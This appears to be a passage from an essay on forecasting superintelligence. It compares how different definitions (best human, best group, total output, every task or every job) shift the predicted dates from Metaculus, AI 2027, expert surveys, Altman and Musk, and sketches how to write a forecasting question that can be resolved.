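The criteria don't limit the number of copies either. They allow the AI computing power and resources similar to those of other AIs at the time, and that allowance grows with the industry. The human benchmark stays fixed at 2021, so an unchanged model could fail the test in 2027 and pass it in 2032. The criteria also don't make clear whether groups count. Humans could design an airliner in 2021, but only in teams of thousands. If that task counts, the question includes part of the best-group standard, though "the best humans in their domain" seems to mean individuals.

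In 2026, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the probability between about 8 months and almost 10 years. Metaculus users expected weak AGI in September 2027, so adding 28 months puts superintelligence in January 2030. Taken at face value, that is ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system", November 2030, which comes from a separate question with a harder test than weak AGI.

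Part of the explanation is that adding medians tends to give too early a date when very long delays are possible. Different people also answered each question, about 1,900 for general AI and only 357 for superintelligence. Still, no one on Metaculus forecast "January 2030" for superintelligence, so it is inaccurate to quote it as the Metaculus date.

A smaller difference in wording also changed the forecast. In October 2025, the median wait after weak AGI was 32.6 months for a superintelligent AI but 22.4 months for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions instead of acting in the world.

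The question resolves according to "widespread media and historical consensus". In the discussion of *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, someone offered to pay $10,000, in January 2025 dollars, if the question resolves by the end of 2028. A reader objected that a media consensus doesn't require AI to automate anything. That objection looks stronger now, because American officials have been calling all AI "super intelligence" since September 2026, and a careless judge could find plenty of articles saying that superintelligence has arrived.

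### How far above the best person

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, uses a stricter standard. It defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the scenario, such an AI arrives around the end of 2027, about nine months after AI first matches the best human programmers.

The project's later model, from December 2025, has two separate milestones. The first is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the Metaculus test if football is left out. The second, superintelligence, is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional.

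Suppose a typical professional scores 50 on some task and the best human scores 100. The first milestone is then at 100 and superintelligence is at 200. This gives "significantly" a definite meaning, at least where scores have sensible units. At release, the model's forecast for superintelligence was in the 2030s, several years later than the scenario's, and the project has since revised its dates. The old and new dates are comparable only if both refer to the same milestone.

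### Every task or every job

The largest survey of AI researchers found that the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in late 2023. Those who estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

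A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. This makes the 69-year gap hard to explain by a difference between the two milestones. People thinking about jobs may picture particular ones, such as nursing or teaching, and notice difficulties that don't occur to them when they think about "every task".

*Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* analyses the survey and puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Two headlines could therefore both cite experts, with one reporting even odds by 2047 and the other a 20% chance by 2048.

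The survey's human baseline is lower than the best-human standard, because "human workers" suggests the people an employer would ordinarily hire. But the machine also has to be cheaper, a condition missing from every definition of superintelligence so far. An AI that costs $200 an hour and writes better contracts than any lawyer meets the survey's standard for that task if lawyers cost $300. The same AI doesn't meet it for taking restaurant bookings, however well it takes them, if people will do the job for $15.

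An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked when machines would "collectively" be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. This definition allows a different machine for each task, so thousands of narrow programs could meet it without anyone building a general one. The paper also uses the abbreviation HLMI for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence, because earlier surveys had defined the two differently.

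### Altman and the data centres

Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave his collective forecast in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everywhere else by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and added that OpenAI could be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported a similar forecast from him in March, about "cognitive capacity".

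This is closest to the total-output standard, but it measures capacity, which could be idle, and compares the inside of data centres with everywhere else. An AI on someone's laptop would therefore count on the same side as the people.

Counting operations per second gives one check on the forecast. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose that was a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. By the end of 2028 the total would reach about 266 million H100s, or 2.7 × 10²³ operations a second. Bostrom's and Kurzweil's estimates put all living human brains combined at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations a second, so the data centres would fall short by a factor of between 4 and 4,000.

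Counting hours of work gives the opposite answer. Li and Bye's highest estimate is that by the end of 2027, a year before Altman's date, AI could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, more than twice the world's workforce. So unless Altman and his critics agree on a measure beforehand, both could claim to be right at the end of 2028.

Altman used the best-human standard in the same speech. He said that a superintelligence would, "at some point on its development curve", run a major company better than any executive or do better research than the best scientists. He gave no date for that point. He said that "early versions" of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but those versions might arrive before AI reaches that point. The 2028 forecast could come true while every large company's human chief executive was still better at the job than any AI.

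### Musk's five years

Musk is unusual in giving separate dates for the individual and collective standards. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He thought it would probably be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031.

Musk had said something similar before. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media*, Marcus (2026) quotes a version from April 2024 alongside one from August 2026.

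| When Musk said it | Better than any one person | Better than everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | About 2029 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | – | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | End of 2027 | – |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, the collective date moved back by about as much time as had passed, 27 months, so it is still five years away. The individual date moved back by two years. The phrase "five years" therefore seems to carry little information, though this doesn't show that the latest forecasts are wrong, since AI has improved enormously in that time.

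Musk's wording also changed. In 2024 he compared the total "sentient compute" of AI with that of all humans, which sounds like Kurzweil's sum of brains but also requires deciding which computers are sentient. "Smarter than all of humanity collectively" could instead mean the best-group standard. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Hungarian report of an interview with The Economist, says his July forecast covered humanity's total intelligence, including its knowledge, behaviour and culture. It is hard to see how anyone would measure AI's culture against humanity's.

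Headlines can omit whether a forecast compares AI with one person or with all of humanity. Ingham (2026) covered Musk's July forecast under the title *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, which doesn't mention humanity as a whole. A reader who took "human intelligence" to mean one person's intelligence would think Musk had become much more cautious, since he expected AI to surpass that by 2027.

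The August forecast is the easiest to check. Musk wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, excluding tasks that involve "shaping atoms". The forecast gives a date and some idea of the tasks, but doesn't specify which humans the AI has to beat. Marcus, a longtime critic of such forecasts, doubts it and points out that AI still makes things up and hasn't written a Pulitzer-worthy novel. A novel is digital, so writing one would be a fair test if he and Musk agreed on a judge. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both the 2024 and the 2026 forecast and got no reply.

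Some AGI forecasts add to the confusion by giving the same year for a lower standard. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that the DeepMind co-founder thinks "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, is more likely than not by the end of 2027. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), and means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg and Musk both point to 2027, but a system that performs worse than experts in every field could fulfil Legg's forecast.

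### One trend, several dates

An invented example shows how much of a disagreement about dates can come from the standard alone. Suppose everyone agrees on the following:

- On its weakest cognitive task, one instance of the best AI scores 60 at the start of 2027 and gains 10 points a year.
- On the same scale, a typical professional scores 50, the best human 100 and the best possible group 130.
- A team of 10,000 copies scores 20 points more than one instance.
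- All AI together does the work of 10 million people at the start of 2027, and humanity's cognitive work equals that of 4 billion full-time workers.

If t is the number of years since the start of 2027 and g is the yearly growth in AI workers, then

score of one instance = 60 + 10t

number of AI workers = 10 million × g^t

AI has to grow 400-fold to match humanity's output. If it grows by a factor of g each year, that takes log 400 / log g years, which is 2.6 years for a g of 10 and 6.5 years for a g of 2.5. A g of 10 matches the conservative estimate by Genewein and colleagues for growth in effective computing power, and 2.5 is roughly the growth in chips alone.

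| Standard | What counts as the system | Date if g = 10 | Date if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-human | 10,000 copies | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Total-output | All AI | August 2029 | July 2033 |
| Best-human | One instance | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| Best-group | 10,000 copies | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| Best-group | One instance | January 2034 | January 2034 |

The forecasters agree on every fact about the technology, but their dates for superintelligence span five years. The order in which AI meets their standards also depends on how fast computing grows. AI overtakes humanity's total output before a single instance can beat the best human if growth is fast, but only after 10,000 copies can beat any group of people if growth is slow.

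A system that beats the best human group also beats the best individual human, so the same system can't meet the group standard before the individual one. The order can reverse if one forecaster means a team of copies and another means a single instance. If 10,000 copies working as a team scored 40 points more than one instance, the team would beat every human group in January 2030, a year before one instance beat the best human.

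The dates above are for the weakest task. If the AI scores 30 points higher on a typical task, one instance beats the best human on that task in January 2028. The AI might then meet the "most cognitive tasks" standard three years before the "every cognitive task" standard. The AI Futures Project's later definition is stricter. It requires a score of 200, because the best human is 50 points above the professional, and one instance reaches that score in January 2041.

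All this assumes that ability rises steadily. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in computing could produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or anything in between. AI that does AI research could make ability grow faster still. Suppose the yearly gain doubles each year, from 10 points to 20, 40 and 80. One instance then scores 60, 70, 90, 130 and 210 at the start of successive years.

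| Score needed by one instance | Steady gains | Gains that double each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (best human) | January 2031 | April 2029 |
| 130 (best group) | January 2034 | January 2030 |
| 200 (AI Futures Project) | January 2041 | November 2030 |

The gap between the first and last milestones shrinks from ten years to about 19 months. The choice of definition therefore matters fairly little to people who expect an intelligence explosion, because they expect AI to pass every milestone soon. For someone who expects slow progress, that choice may matter more than any fact about AI. Different expectations about speed may explain why the AI 2027 scenario fits its milestones into months, while Musk, at Davos, left three to five years between his.

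### Writing a question that someone can settle

Vague forecasting questions can easily fail. Metaculus once asked when an AI program would be better than humans at making forecasts on its site. The community's answer was August 2032, but the site annulled the question, so no answer was judged right or wrong. Narrower questions, such as whether a bot will win a tournament, work better because anyone can look up the result. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that a bot would win one of the site's seasonal Metaculus Cups before 2030.

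Even a carefully worded question can be read in two ways, and the forecast can change with the reading. When Astral Codex Ten asked a leading human forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, she answered 5% to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. The word "superintelligence" is far more ambiguous than "colds".

A forecasting question about superintelligence must first specify the tasks. At the end of 2024, Marcus proposed ten sample challenges to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Ordinary people could do some of them, but only exceptional people could do the others. Ten tasks are enough for a bet, but far too few to represent "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The question must also specify which humans the system has to beat, what tools they may use, how much each side may spend, which copies count as one system, and who judges the result.

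A group of people, rather than a formula, can judge whether an AI has met the standard. Many questions in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council", a panel willing to reach a subjective judgment. Subjective judgment is probably unavoidable for tasks like writing novels, but the forecast then depends partly on who sits on the panel, so the question should name its members.

A usable question might be "In what year will an AI system first win at least 190 of 200 contests under these terms?"

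- **Tasks:** a panel writes ten problems in each of 20 fields in 2027 and keeps them secret.
- **Humans:** a team of 50 specialists works on each problem in 2027, with the tools of that year except frontier AI.
- **Budget:** each side gets $1 million and 30 days per problem, including the cost of any experiments.
- **System:** all the instances that one operator directs at the problem count together, along with anything they build within the budget.
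- **Judge:** five named experts in each field compare the answers without knowing which came from the AI, and a tie counts as a loss for the AI.

The human side would cost $200 million, which is a lot for a forecasting question but 1/200 of the cost of DeepMind's hypothetical team. It would also have fifty people, far fewer than the best group could include, so an AI win would show only that AI had beaten good professional teams.

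The forecast also depends on whether the budget is set in money or in computation. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, $1 million in 2032 buys about 1,000 times as much computation as in 2027, so a model that failed in 2027 might pass in 2032 without any improvement. Fixing the amount of computation would remove that effect and give a later date. A budget set in money is more useful to someone who wants to know when an ordinary company could afford such a system.
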